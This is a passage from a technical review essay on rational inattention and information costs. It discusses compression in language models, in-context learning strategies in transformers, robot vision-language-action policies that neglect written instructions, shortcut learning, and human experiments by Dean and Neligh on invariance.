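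Two other models did not go through both phases. The 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 completed the first phase but then moved slowly away from the optimum. Pythia 6.9B, an older model, was still gaining information late in training, although the smaller Pythia 1.4B went through both phases. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the OLMo2 model was too small for its data and that Pythia 6.9B had too little training. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory did not predict which models would compress.

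Conklin and colleagues also conclude that pretrained models are close to optimally compressed. They measure this with the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which equals 1 when the hidden vectors hold as much information about the next token as about the input. They could not compute the true bottleneck optimum for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, so they used the line where the two quantities are equal, which they acknowledge is generally a looser bound.

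A model's closeness to this line does not reveal an information penalty, because each nat about the input yields exactly one nat about the target anywhere on the line. An optimal network should therefore keep all the predictive information if β is above 1 and none if β is below 1. The models stopped in between, which could be optimal only if β is exactly 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, none had more than 0.15 of information about single input tokens, while the predictive information available was about 0.7 for the largest vocabulary that could be analysed.

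The ratio also approaches 1 for any model as the token sequences get longer. If every four-token sequence occurred only once in the sample, each group would contain a single vector, whether Conklin and colleagues grouped by input or by target. The two estimates would then be equal, even for an untrained model. This effect could partly explain why models appeared closer to optimal with longer sequences. It can't explain the changes during training, because the sample was the same at every checkpoint.

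The two phases seem fairly robust, since they also appeared with 50 random directions instead of 100 and with two other collections of text. But the estimator ignores the length of each vector and measures only how directions cluster, which doesn't show whether the model has lost information about the input.

A language model almost certainly hasn't lost the information in its prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models, different prompts almost always produce different hidden vectors at the last token, both before and after training. They found no identical vectors in about 5 billion pairs of prompts, and they perfectly reconstructed 20-token prompts from one layer of the small model GPT-2. The forgetting that Conklin and colleagues measured is therefore only geometric. The vectors for different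 tokens came to point in more similar directions, which might affect behaviour because similar vectors tend to produce similar outputs.

There is some evidence that this geometry matters for performance. Across 47 open models, the ratio correlated at 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while information about the next token alone correlated at 0.08. However, the models differ in their data and training methods, which could affect both their geometry and their scores.

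### When transformers memorise their training tasks

Training might also favour simple rules over complex ones. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this in small transformers that had to work out a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. They used three kinds of task:

- In "Balls & Urns", a sequence lists the colours of balls drawn from one urn, and the transformer predicts the next colour.
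- In linear regression, it infers a linear formula from noisy examples and applies it to a new number or set of numbers.
- In classification, it labels an item that resembles one shown earlier in the sequence.

In each case, training used a fixed number D of urns, formulas or labelled items, which Wurgaft and colleagues call the task diversity.

A transformer can solve these tasks in two ways. It can memorise the D training tasks, infer from the prompt which one applies, and predict accordingly. Or it can learn a general method that also works for new tasks. For urns, the general method adds one to each colour's count so far and assigns probabilities in proportion to the totals.

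For example, suppose the balls are red or blue, and the two training urns are 90% and 20% red. A new urn then yields five red balls and five blue ones. The general method predicts red with probability 0.50. The memorising rule allows only the two training urns, assigns the 20% urn a much higher probability, and predicts red with probability 0.24. In the theory's terms, the memorising rule's prior belief contains only the training urns, while the general method's prior treats every mixture of colours as equally likely.

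Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictions, with weight 1/(1 + e^−η) on the memorising rule, where

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − ln 2·[K_M(D)^b − K_G^b]

The first term is the evidence from training. N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the general method's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising rule's. For an ideal learner, this evidence would grow in proportion to N. Networks learn less from each additional step, so Wurgaft and colleagues assumed that loss falls as a power of N, which gives the exponent 1 − α. The second term is the complexity penalty. K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs for the memorising rule and the general method, estimated by compressing their code and data with standard software. The constants α, b and γ come from fitting the formula to the transformer's predictions.

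Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general method. As N grows, the evidence overtakes it and the transformer switches to memorising. The switch occurs when η = 0, or

N* = [ln 2·(K_M(D)^b − K_G^b) / (γ·ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

More training tasks delay the switch to memorising, because the network has more to memorise and usually gains less from it. If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of complexity to loss would quadruple the training time needed. With few tasks, memorising adds so little complexity that it can dominate almost from the start.

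Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in 72 configurations of network width, prompt length and task size, including on combinations of N and D not used for fitting. It explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions for linear regression, agreed with 92% of their classifications, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their predictions for urns. The weight on memorising also closely tracked how near the transformer's output was to each rule. Wider networks memorised more, and their fitted complexity penalty was correspondingly lower.

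This is better evidence of prediction than the classifiers' interpolated accuracies, because three constants describe the behaviour across many stages of training and levels of task diversity. But the constants must be refitted for each new configuration, and the candidate rules must be known in advance. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), for example, needs four candidate rules for sequences in which each item depends on the one before.

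Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, avoid fitted constants by counting what a learner must estimate. With m colours and D urns, memorising requires D(m − 1) numbers, while the general method is one rule with about m² adjustable parameters, however many urns there are. They derived that memorising should take over once the training data contain more than about D × m draws, which is about 16,000 for 32 colours and 512 urns. The learning curves of one-layer transformers closely matched this prediction across different numbers of colours and urns.

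Their result suggests that a complexity penalty may not be necessary. An ideal statistical learner that knew how urns were generated, but not which ones were in the training data, would begin with the general method and move to memorising as it learned the contents of the training urns. A transformer with no separate preference for simplicity might follow the same course because it at first has too little data to memorise the urns accurately.

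### Three different costs

Work on compression often treats three costs as if they were one:

| Cost | What it measures | When it is zero or low |
|---|---|---|
| Information used per decision | Mutual information between input and action | The policy has the same action probabilities for every input |
| Information kept in a representation | Mutual information between input and hidden activity | The hidden activity barely depends on the input |
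| Complexity of the learned rule | Length of the rule's description, or the number of parameters to estimate | A short general rule covers every case |

They can differ widely in an extreme case. Suppose all the training sequences come from one urn that is 70% red. The memorising rule has to store the urn's mixture. It then predicts red with probability 0.7 whatever the prompt contains, so it uses no information per decision. The general method stores no mixture and predicts from the prompt instead. After one draw, it predicts red with probability 2/3 if the draw was red and 1/3 if it wasn't, which uses about 0.05 nats. A network following either rule could still keep the whole prompt in its hidden activity.

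Only the first of these is the cost in Sims's theory. None of the experiments in this section measures it, since the language-model estimates describe hidden vectors and the urn experiments examine which rule a transformer learned. The language-model results are evidence that the geometry of representations changes, but only indirect evidence that keeping information in those representations has a cost.

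The urn experiments provide the strongest evidence, and they support a penalty on complexity, or at least suggest that a complex rule is hard to estimate from limited data. A fixed information penalty on each decision does not easily explain the switch from the general method to memorising. That penalty and the gain from better predictions both recur at every decision, so longer training does not change the balance between them. A network has to learn a complex rule only once, so a penalty on the rule's complexity matters less the more data the network has to learn from.

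## Robot policies that ignore the instruction

Compression studies measure what a network keeps in its hidden activity. Robot policies allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can change one input and see whether the actions change. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot arm movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations.

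These policies often act on the images alone. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three of them in familiar scenes with new but feasible instructions. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials. In 78.6%, it instead completed the task it had learned in that scene. The figures were 9.6% and 45.0% for π0, and 13.2% and 60.9% for its successor, π0.5.

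### Why the instruction adds so little

The likely explanation is that the image already reveals the task. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action. Given the image, the information that actions carry about the instruction is

I(a;ℓ|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) ≤ H(ℓ|v)

where H(ℓ|v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. The inequality holds because the uncertainty H(ℓ|a,v) can't be negative. If ten equally common tasks share a scene, H(ℓ|v) is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations in a scene and another for 5%, it is 0.20 nats. And if each scene goes with a single task, it is zero.

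Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, use this bound to show how little a policy loses by dropping the instruction:

1. Imitation training rewards the policy for giving a high probability to the demonstrated action. The lowest average loss it can reach is H(a|v,ℓ) with the instruction and H(a|v) without it.
2. The difference between these two losses is also I(a;ℓ|v), because mutual information is symmetric.
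3. So if H(ℓ|v) is at most ε, the best policy without the instruction has a loss at most ε above the best policy with it.

Many of these models train on a squared error instead of this loss, but a fully redundant instruction is just as useless there.

When ε is close to zero, even a small preference for simpler rules can determine which policy training produces. Xu and co-authors argue that a policy without the instruction is simpler because it ignores one input, and conclude that training will find it. This step is weaker than the others, because a policy that ignores the instruction has to recognise the task from the image, which might take a more complex rule than telling ten short sentences apart. The bound shows that the image-only policy does nearly as well in training, but not that training will find it.

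### Policies trained without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the instruction matters by hiding it throughout training. The experiments used a policy built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and two simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa and LIBERO. The table gives success rates.

| Benchmark | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
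| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so a skilled robot that guessed the task would succeed about 10% of the time. Without instructions, the policy succeeded at almost exactly that rate. In the other three LIBERO sets, each scene has only one task, and the policy did nearly as well without instructions as with them.

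The RoboCasa average combines tasks with different results. The policy without instructions did slightly better than the policy with them on six tasks that involve closing a door or drawer (54.0% against 50.3%), but much worse on four tasks that involve moving an object off a plate (42.0% against 58.5%). The instruction is therefore useful for some RoboCasa tasks.

Lian and colleagues also trained policies on two collections of real robot recordings and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different from the recordings. The policy without instructions had a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions, but its success rate in SimplerEnv was near zero, compared with 55.2%. They suggest that it had learned to recognise tasks from details such as lighting or background, which no longer indicated the task in the simulation. Ignoring the instruction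 can therefore be nearly optimal in training and still fail when the environment changes. This is consistent with rational inattention, under which choices are only expected to be good in states that are possible under the prior belief.

However, the difference in training loss is not negligible, and it probably understates how much the instruction matters, because the loss is an average over all the frames of a demonstration. Once the arm is moving towards the stove, the image shows which task is under way, so the instruction matters mostly in the first few frames. A policy can therefore have a fairly low average loss and still choose the wrong task.

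These runs show that the instruction is often unnecessary, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them. The policies in these runs never received instructions, so they could not have learned to use them.

### Removing an input from a trained policy

Fang and colleagues took policies trained with instructions and tested them with the instruction left blank. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. The models differed most on LIBERO Object, where OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 98.2% of trials without an instruction and π0 in only 26.8%. Lian's policy without instructions succeeded in 99.6% of trials there, so π0 must have come to depend on an input it didn't need.

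Some of this drop may have occurred because a blank instruction is unfamiliar, not because it lacks information. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that π0.5 and another model, GR00T N1.7, reacted strongly to empty instructions and even more strongly to changed directions. They reacted much less to rewording or to the names of absent objects. So the instruction affects these policies, but they seem to miss much of its content.

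In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. They trained a small policy on short movements in one direction, such as lowering an object or moving it to the left. They measured how often its movement matched the instruction in 100 cases, where choosing a direction at random would match half the time.

| Image | Movements that matched the instruction |
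|---|---|
| The original image | 98% |
| No image | 63% |
| Another image from the same scene | 66% |
| An image from the opposite movement | 35% |

The policy seemed to follow instructions almost perfectly, but much of this depended on the image indicating the same movement. When the image and the instruction conflicted, the policy usually followed the image. Still, a policy that ignored the instruction completely should have matched it in only about 2% of these conflicts, so the instruction probably had some influence. The robot's position could also have contributed, because Lin and colleagues left it unchanged.

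### Which redundant input is dropped

Rational inattention can't predict whether a policy will infer the task from the image or from the instruction. In training, the two kinds of policy take the same actions in the same situations, so they earn the same reward and use the same amount of information. No value of λ therefore favours one over the other.

The image can be partly redundant too. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that outside LIBERO Goal, either the scene or the instruction alone is usually enough to identify the task. If the milk is always in the same place, a policy can decide where to reach from the word "milk", without using the image to locate it.

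In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) placed six models in a familiar scene and asked for a different object from the one in the scene's original task. The requested object was not in its usual place. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA ignored the instruction and reached for the place that belonged to the original task. The three π models (π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5) responded to the instruction but ignored the object's position, reaching for the place where it had stood in training.

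Zhang and colleagues also found that π0.5 had learned two routes from the instruction to the action. In one, the instruction affects how the network processes the image, which helps it find the named object, and in the other, the instruction affects the action directly. When the object had moved, π0.5 reached it in 29 of 200 trials, compared with 0 when the route through the image was blocked and 64 when the direct route was blocked. π0.5 relied heavily on the direct route even though it was almost unnecessary in training, since blocking it in the original scenes still let π0.5 reach the object in 199 of 200 trials.

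Chen and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 381 trials with changed scenes or instructions. π0.5 carried out a task from its training, or a mixture of such tasks, in 69% of trials, and its movements became incoherent in only 4%. Sometimes a new instruction made it switch to a different task from training, so it was not ignoring instructions entirely. It also used the image to adjust its movements. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly. Each time, the arm followed the shifted object in the usual place instead of the one named in the instruction.

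The training data alone do not determine which input a policy uses. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. SmolVLA never carried out the task that matched the camera angle instead of the instruction. With PaliGemma as its vision-language component, it often carried out the task that matched the angle. But SmolVLA was one of the models that followed the scene in Zhang's experiment, so which input it uses seems to depend on the task as well as on its design. Some cues may be easier for a particular network to extract.

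### Rewarding information about the instruction

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, reverses the idea of an information price by rewarding the policy for using the instruction. The reward is

ln [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)] = ln p(ℓ|a,v) − ln p(ℓ|v)

where π(a|v,ℓ) is the policy and p(a|v) is its counterpart without the instruction. The left side is the log ratio that MI-SARSA subtracts from its reward, except that the default now depends on the image and the sign is positive. Its average is I(a;ℓ|v).

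The bound on redundant inputs limits this approach. If each scene in the training data appears with only one task, I(a;ℓ|v) is zero for every policy, so there is nothing to reward. LangForce can still produce a training signal because it replaces the true probabilities with the model's own estimates. Its reward raises the probability the model assigns to the instruction after processing the image and 64 learned "action" tokens. But at that point the tokens have access only to the image, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that the image lacks. The reward may help by making the tokens represent the parts of the image that matter for the task, but it doesn't measure how much the policy uses the instruction.

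LangForce raised the success rate on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. Without the information reward, the method reached 61.3%, so the reward accounts for slightly less than half of the gain. Tripling the reward's weight lowered the success rate to 61.6%.

Lian and colleagues also tried to measure H(ℓ|v) on LIBERO Goal, where there are only ten possible instructions and the true uncertainty is therefore at most 2.30 nats for the whole instruction. They used the model's error in predicting the instruction from the image, which was 9.47 nats per word or word fragment with LangForce and 8.51 without it. They interpret the higher figure as healthy uncertainty about the task, but the measurements mainly show that both models had become poor at predicting text.

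Greater reliance on the instruction can also make a policy worse at using the image. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared LangForce with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, which changes either the instruction or the positions of objects. With new instructions in the Spatial set, LangForce succeeded in 48% of trials and π0.5 in 1%. With moved objects in the Goal set, LangForce succeeded in 4% and π0.5 in 38%.

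### Other remedies

The most direct remedy is to collect data in which neither input is redundant. Lian and colleagues recommend recording several tasks in each scene. Chen and colleagues addressed the opposite problem, using demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. On a real robot, with the total fixed at 400 demonstrations, this raised success with objects in new positions from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. The scenes must also look different enough. In an early version of the method, mirroring the scenes front to back changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

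Other researchers changed the order of training. In their 2025 paper, Xu and his co-authors first trained a policy on images alone, then froze it and trained additional layers to use the instruction. Their 2026 method, APT, also starts with images alone but continues to train the whole action network after adding instructions. Lin and colleagues instead included 33,000 short movements with instructions but no images in their pretraining. Both approaches improved performance even though they leave out opposite inputs. Some of the benefit probably comes from extra training in producing movements, which would help the policy use whichever input it had neglected.

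Gerigk and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the task from the image features, while training the features to make the classifier fail. This made the image a less stable guide to the task and often eliminated the shortcut.

Two other methods leave the trained policy unchanged. Fang and colleagues compute the action with and without the instruction, then exaggerate the difference. Zhang and colleagues strengthen the instruction's effect through the image and remove its direct effect. When objects had moved, this worked much better than exaggerating the instruction's whole effect, which can also strengthen the policy's tendency to move towards an object's old place.

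| Source | Remedy | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | Reward information about the instruction | SimplerEnv | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Add scenes that require different movements | LIBERO-PRO, moved objects | 36% | 59% |
| Lin and colleagues | Pretrain partly without images | Real robot | 38.3% | 83.3% |
| Fang and colleagues | Exaggerate the instruction's effect | New instructions in LIBERO scenes | 13.2% | 16.8% |
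| Zhang and colleagues | Adjust the two routes separately | LIBERO-PRO Object, moved objects | 16.6% | 40.8% |

It is too early to rank the remedies by these gains, because the tests and starting models differ, and even results on the same benchmark can conflict. Xu and colleagues reported an average success rate on LIBERO-PRO of 27% for APT, 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. But when Zhang and colleagues ran the test with moved objects, APT did worse than π0.5, at 18.8% against 31.7%. They also measured 29.6% for π0.5 with new instructions, where the APT study had found about 1%.

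### Redundancy without an information price

The bound correctly predicts that policies will need the instruction on LIBERO Goal and can do without it where the scene identifies the task. But this prediction doesn't require a penalty on information, because a policy can ignore a redundant instruction without loss even at λ = 0. A positive penalty also wouldn't explain why a policy uses the image rather than the instruction, since both choices use the same amount of information. The neglect in these experiments is therefore not evidence that the policies behave as if using information were penalized.

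Scenes in which the instruction is *almost* redundant would be a better test. Suppose 95% of the demonstrations in a scene show one task and 5% show another. With no penalty for using information, a fully trained policy should still use the instruction to tell the tasks apart. As with the pneumonia network, a constant penalty per nat would make a policy trained on log-likelihood use either all the useful information or none. A penalty high enough to make the policy ignore the instruction in this scene would also make it ignore the instruction on LIBERO Goal, where trained policies do use it.

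If training instead penalizes the complexity of the learned rule, the penalty matters less as the training data grow. The policy should then ignore the instruction after few demonstrations of the rare task and begin to use it after more, even if the proportions stay at 95 to 5. An experimenter could test this by varying the number of demonstrations and the share of the rare task separately.

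## Inputs ignored because they are hard to extract

Some robot policies follow the image and others follow the instruction, possibly because networks use whichever input is easier to extract. This would violate invariance, the theory's prediction that only the content of an input matters.

Machine-learning researchers study such preferences as shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, a network trained to recognise water birds may learn to recognise the water in the background instead of the birds. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two reasons a network might use a feature: its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). Availability shouldn't matter in a rational inattention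 model with a mutual-information cost.

### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data with two features, a "core" feature and a "shortcut". Each is a number that tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign gives the right class. In the main experiments, predictivity was 90% for the core feature and at most 90% for the shortcut.

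The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives 100 inputs,

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

where z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core features, w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set the scale of each feature. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more prominent without changing what the input reveals, since a simple linear formula can recover both numbers exactly at any scale. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing a feature through layers of a random network, so that recovering it took a more complicated calculation.

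Using the shortcut can improve classification, because two imperfect features can be better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. In their data, the features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the core feature's predictivity is 90% and the shortcut's is 85%, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. If the shortcut's predictivity falls to about 78%, its optimal weight is zero, because it adds nothing once the core feature is known. A rationally inattentive network should then ignore the shortcut if using it takes any processing capacity.

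Each trained network was tested on a grid of 900 combinations of the shortcut feature and the core feature. A network's reliance on the shortcut is how closely its decisions follow the sign of the shortcut, minus how closely they follow the sign of the core feature. Its shortcut bias is this reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut's scale was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. The bias was larger in deeper networks. It was small in linear models, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh neurons was enough to produce it.

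The same thing happened with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour carried one feature and its size determined that feature's availability. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured a circle four times as large as the square even when the circle's colour was less predictive.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. They proved that scale doesn't bias a linear network, but that a ReLU network depends more on whichever feature has the larger product of scale and μ, the feature's average in the positive class. If the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the shortcut should dominate once its scale is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature. The proof relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias. The bias could be tiny, because the two features differ only in the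 ninth derivative of the measure used in the proof.

The artificial data are strong evidence against invariance, because rescaling a feature changes which feature the network uses, even though it changes neither the rewards nor what an ideal reader could learn.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds and found that the networks relied on the background more than an optimal classifier would. They concluded that the background was more available than the bird. But they would have drawn the same conclusion from any reliance that predictivity can't explain, so the result doesn't test whether availability is the cause. In a better test, they shrank the background or removed its colour, which made networks more accurate on images where the bird and the background indicated different classes. But removing colour may also remove some of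 the background's evidence about the class.

### Features that a network learns first

One explanation for availability is that networks learn some features faster than others. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, develop this idea using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks learn. It breaks down what a network learns into separate patterns, each with its own learning speed. If training minimises squared error, the share of the error in pattern i that remains after time t is

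exp(−η·kᵢ·t)

where η is the learning rate and kᵢ is the pattern's speed. If one pattern has ten times the speed of another, then by the time the network has removed 99% of the error in the fast pattern, it has removed only 37% of the error in the slow one.

This helps explain why scale matters. A linear model with uncorrelated inputs learns each feature at a speed proportional to the square of the feature's scale. If one feature has 64 times the scale of another, the model learns it about 4,000 times as fast, and stopping training early would leave the smaller feature almost unused. With enough training the model would learn both, which fits Hermann's finding that linear models had little bias.

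Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts tend to be among the fastest patterns. In one dataset, a network has to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a small patch appears in one corner of 95% of the images in the first group and 5% of those in the second. The fastest patterns focused on the patch in this dataset and on the background in photographs of birds.

Lim and colleagues also show that the fast patterns can keep more influence after training. They consider a linear network trained on data that form clusters at right angles to one another. The size of the weight on each cluster's direction is

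πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its distance from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters contain 95% and 5% of the data, with m = 1. If v is also 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If v is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83. So the larger cluster dominates when the data are noisy, but much less when they are not.

However, these are the weights of the best linear predictor for the training data. The smaller cluster has little influence because it is rare, not because it is hard to extract. This part of the result is less like a violation of invariance than like the theory's prediction that policies miss rare states more often than common ones.

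Shortcut learning can also occur without any difference in availability. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the solutions' scores, so stretching the scores without changing their order has no effect on either algorithm. But when Tanaka and colleagues stretched the scores in the test problems this way, the share of variance that the model explained fell from 85% to 23%. A model that used only the ranks of the scores explained 66% both before and after.

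The first model had relied on the size of the scores, which is consistent with rational inattention because the size helped it predict the answer in training. To show a violation of invariance, an experiment has to change the form of an input without changing how well it predicts the answer, as Hermann and colleagues did.

### Moving a fact within a long prompt

Language models allow a similar test, because an experimenter can move the same fact to different positions in a long prompt. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of the prompt than at the beginning or the end. Models have changed greatly since then, so this result may not hold for current ones.

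Rational inattention with a mutual-information cost cannot explain this behavior, even if important facts were usually near the beginning or end of the model's training texts. Moving a fact doesn't change the reward for each answer, so under the logit rule accuracy should be the same at every position with nonzero probability under the prior, including rare ones.

A model that answers every question correctly would pass this test whatever its cost of information, so the questions must be hard enough for the model to make some errors.

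### People violate invariance too

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four experiments on students. Participants in each saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could earn the most by counting the balls, but very few did.

The first experiment, with 28 people, tested Matějka and McKay's prediction that a new action can make an existing one more popular. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls. A safe action was worth 50 points, and a risky one slightly less with 49 red balls and slightly more with 51. Dean and Neligh then added a third action, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. The share who chose the risky action when there were 51 red balls rose from 28% to 56%. This contradicts models in which people have random tastes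 or see the screen with a fixed accuracy.

The second experiment, which Caplin and his co-authors later re-analysed, varied the reward for a correct answer. As the reward rose from 5 to 95 points, the accuracy of the 52 participants rose from 67% to 75%. 81% of them showed no significant violation of NIAS or NIAC, so some cost of information could explain their choices.

Mutual information predicts a much larger rise in accuracy. An accuracy of 67% for 5 points implies an information price of about 7 points per nat. At that price, people should be right 99.7% of the time for 40 points, but their accuracy of 75% for 95 points implies a price of about 86. Dean and Neligh also found that accuracy rose too little within individuals, so averaging over people with different prices can't be the whole explanation. In 221 comparisons of the same person at two reward levels, accuracy rose significantly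 less than predicted in 66 and significantly more in 8.

In the third experiment, 54 people faced prior probabilities between 50% and 85%. Under the mutual information model, beliefs after each action should stay the same until the prior passes a threshold, after which people should stop looking. The results partly matched this prediction. Among people who should have kept looking, only one of six comparisons showed a significant change in beliefs. Between 33% and 46% of those who should have stopped always chose the answer with the higher prior probability, compared with 3% to 14% of those who should have continued.

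The fourth experiment tested invariance directly. Twenty-three people judged whether more than 50 of the balls were red, for a reward of $10. The number of red balls had between 8 and 20 possible values, ranging from 41 to 60 in the widest version. Because 51 and 60 red balls have the same correct answer and the same reward, mutual information implies equal accuracy for both. Instead, accuracy rose by about 3.2 percentage points with each ball further from 50.

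Dean and Neligh also tried a version with letters, which they later left out of the paper for brevity. In it, 24 people had to find the most frequent letter in a grid and decide whether it came before or after N in the alphabet. Their accuracy didn't depend on the letter's distance from N. This suggests that invariance can hold when states with the same payoff are about equally hard to identify, and that it fails in the ball task because 49 and 51 red balls are hard to tell apart.

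*Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (Walker-Jones, 2019) explains why mutual information rules out the behaviour in the ball task. In its example, a screen shows 40, 49, 51 or 60 red balls with equal probability, and accepting a bet pays off only if most of the balls are blue. A person who accepts with probabilities of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% respectively is right 80% of the time and uses 0.23 nats of information. Someone who accepts with probabilities of 80%, 80%, 20% and 20% is right just as often but uses only 0.19 nats. The first person's extra information is about the size of the majority, which does not affect the reward.

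Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 5*, judges that the prediction of fixed beliefs "did okay(ish)" in these experiments and that invariance did badly.

### Costs that depend on similarity

Economists have responded by changing the cost so that similar states are harder to tell apart. Hébert and Woodford proposed dividing the states into overlapping neighbourhoods and charging for information within each one. In the notation used here, the cost becomes

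Σᵢ λᵢ·μ(Xᵢ)·I(A;S | S in Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is a neighbourhood, μ(Xᵢ) is its prior probability and λᵢ is its information price. Dean and Neligh used one neighbourhood containing all the states, which gives the usual mutual-information cost, and a small neighbourhood for each pair of adjacent states.

This can reverse the comparison in Walker-Jones's example. The small neighbourhoods are {40, 49}, {49, 51} and {51, 60}. Before multiplying by the price, their costs sum to 0.074 nats for the person whose choices change gradually and 0.096 nats for the person whose choices change abruptly. The abrupt change costs more because it requires reliably telling 49 from 51. If the price in the small neighbourhoods is more than about 1.4 times the price in the large one, the gradual policy has the lower total cost.

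The new cost function fits the fourth experiment much better. Dean and Neligh compared models by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. It fell from 485 with mutual information to 326 with neighbourhoods. But neighbourhoods make no difference when there are only two states, so explaining why people responded so little to higher rewards in the second experiment required another parameter.

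When the state can take any value in a range, the small neighbourhoods lead to a cost based on Fisher information, which measures how quickly behaviour changes as the state changes. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, studies this cost for a choice between two actions:

λ ∫ μ(s)·p′(s)² / [p(s)(1 − p(s))] ds

Here p(s) is the probability of choosing one of the actions, and p′(s) is its slope. A sudden jump in p would have an infinite cost. Zhang proves that if all states are equally likely and the advantage of one action increases with the state, any optimal policy that uses information follows an S-shaped curve. Psychologists have long found such curves in experiments on perception.

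Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, introduce a broader family of costs called f-information. It replaces the KL divergence in the mutual-information cost with other measures of divergence. In a simple version, the cost is

λ · min_q Σₛ μ(s) Σₐ q(a)·φ(P(a|s)/q(a))

where φ is a convex function with a minimum of zero at 1, and q is the fixed distribution of actions that makes the total as small as possible. If φ(x) = x ln x − x + 1, the cost is mutual information and q is the default.

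The comparison that led to the logit rule now gives a different formula. Shifting probability towards action a raises the reward by r(a,s) and the cost by λφ′(P(a|s)/q(a)). At the optimum, the difference must be the same for every action in use, so

P(a|s) = q(a)·g([r(a,s) − m(s)]/λ)

where g is the inverse of φ′, and m(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. For mutual information, g is the exponential function and the formula is the logit rule. If instead φ(x) = (x − 1)²/2, g is a straight line. With two equally likely states and a reward of r for a correct answer, accuracy is then 1/2 + r/(4λ) until it reaches 100%.

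This simple version can describe people's slow response to incentives, but it keeps invariance, because a state still affects choices only through its rewards. Bloedel and colleagues therefore add versions that take similarity into account. In one, the agent sorts similar states into groups, learns which group contains the true state, and then learns about the states within it.

### Measuring the cost beforehand

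A more flexible cost fits more behaviour, but it also rules out less. For two equally likely states and two actions, the f-information formula implies

φ′(2p) − φ′(2 − 2p) = r/λ

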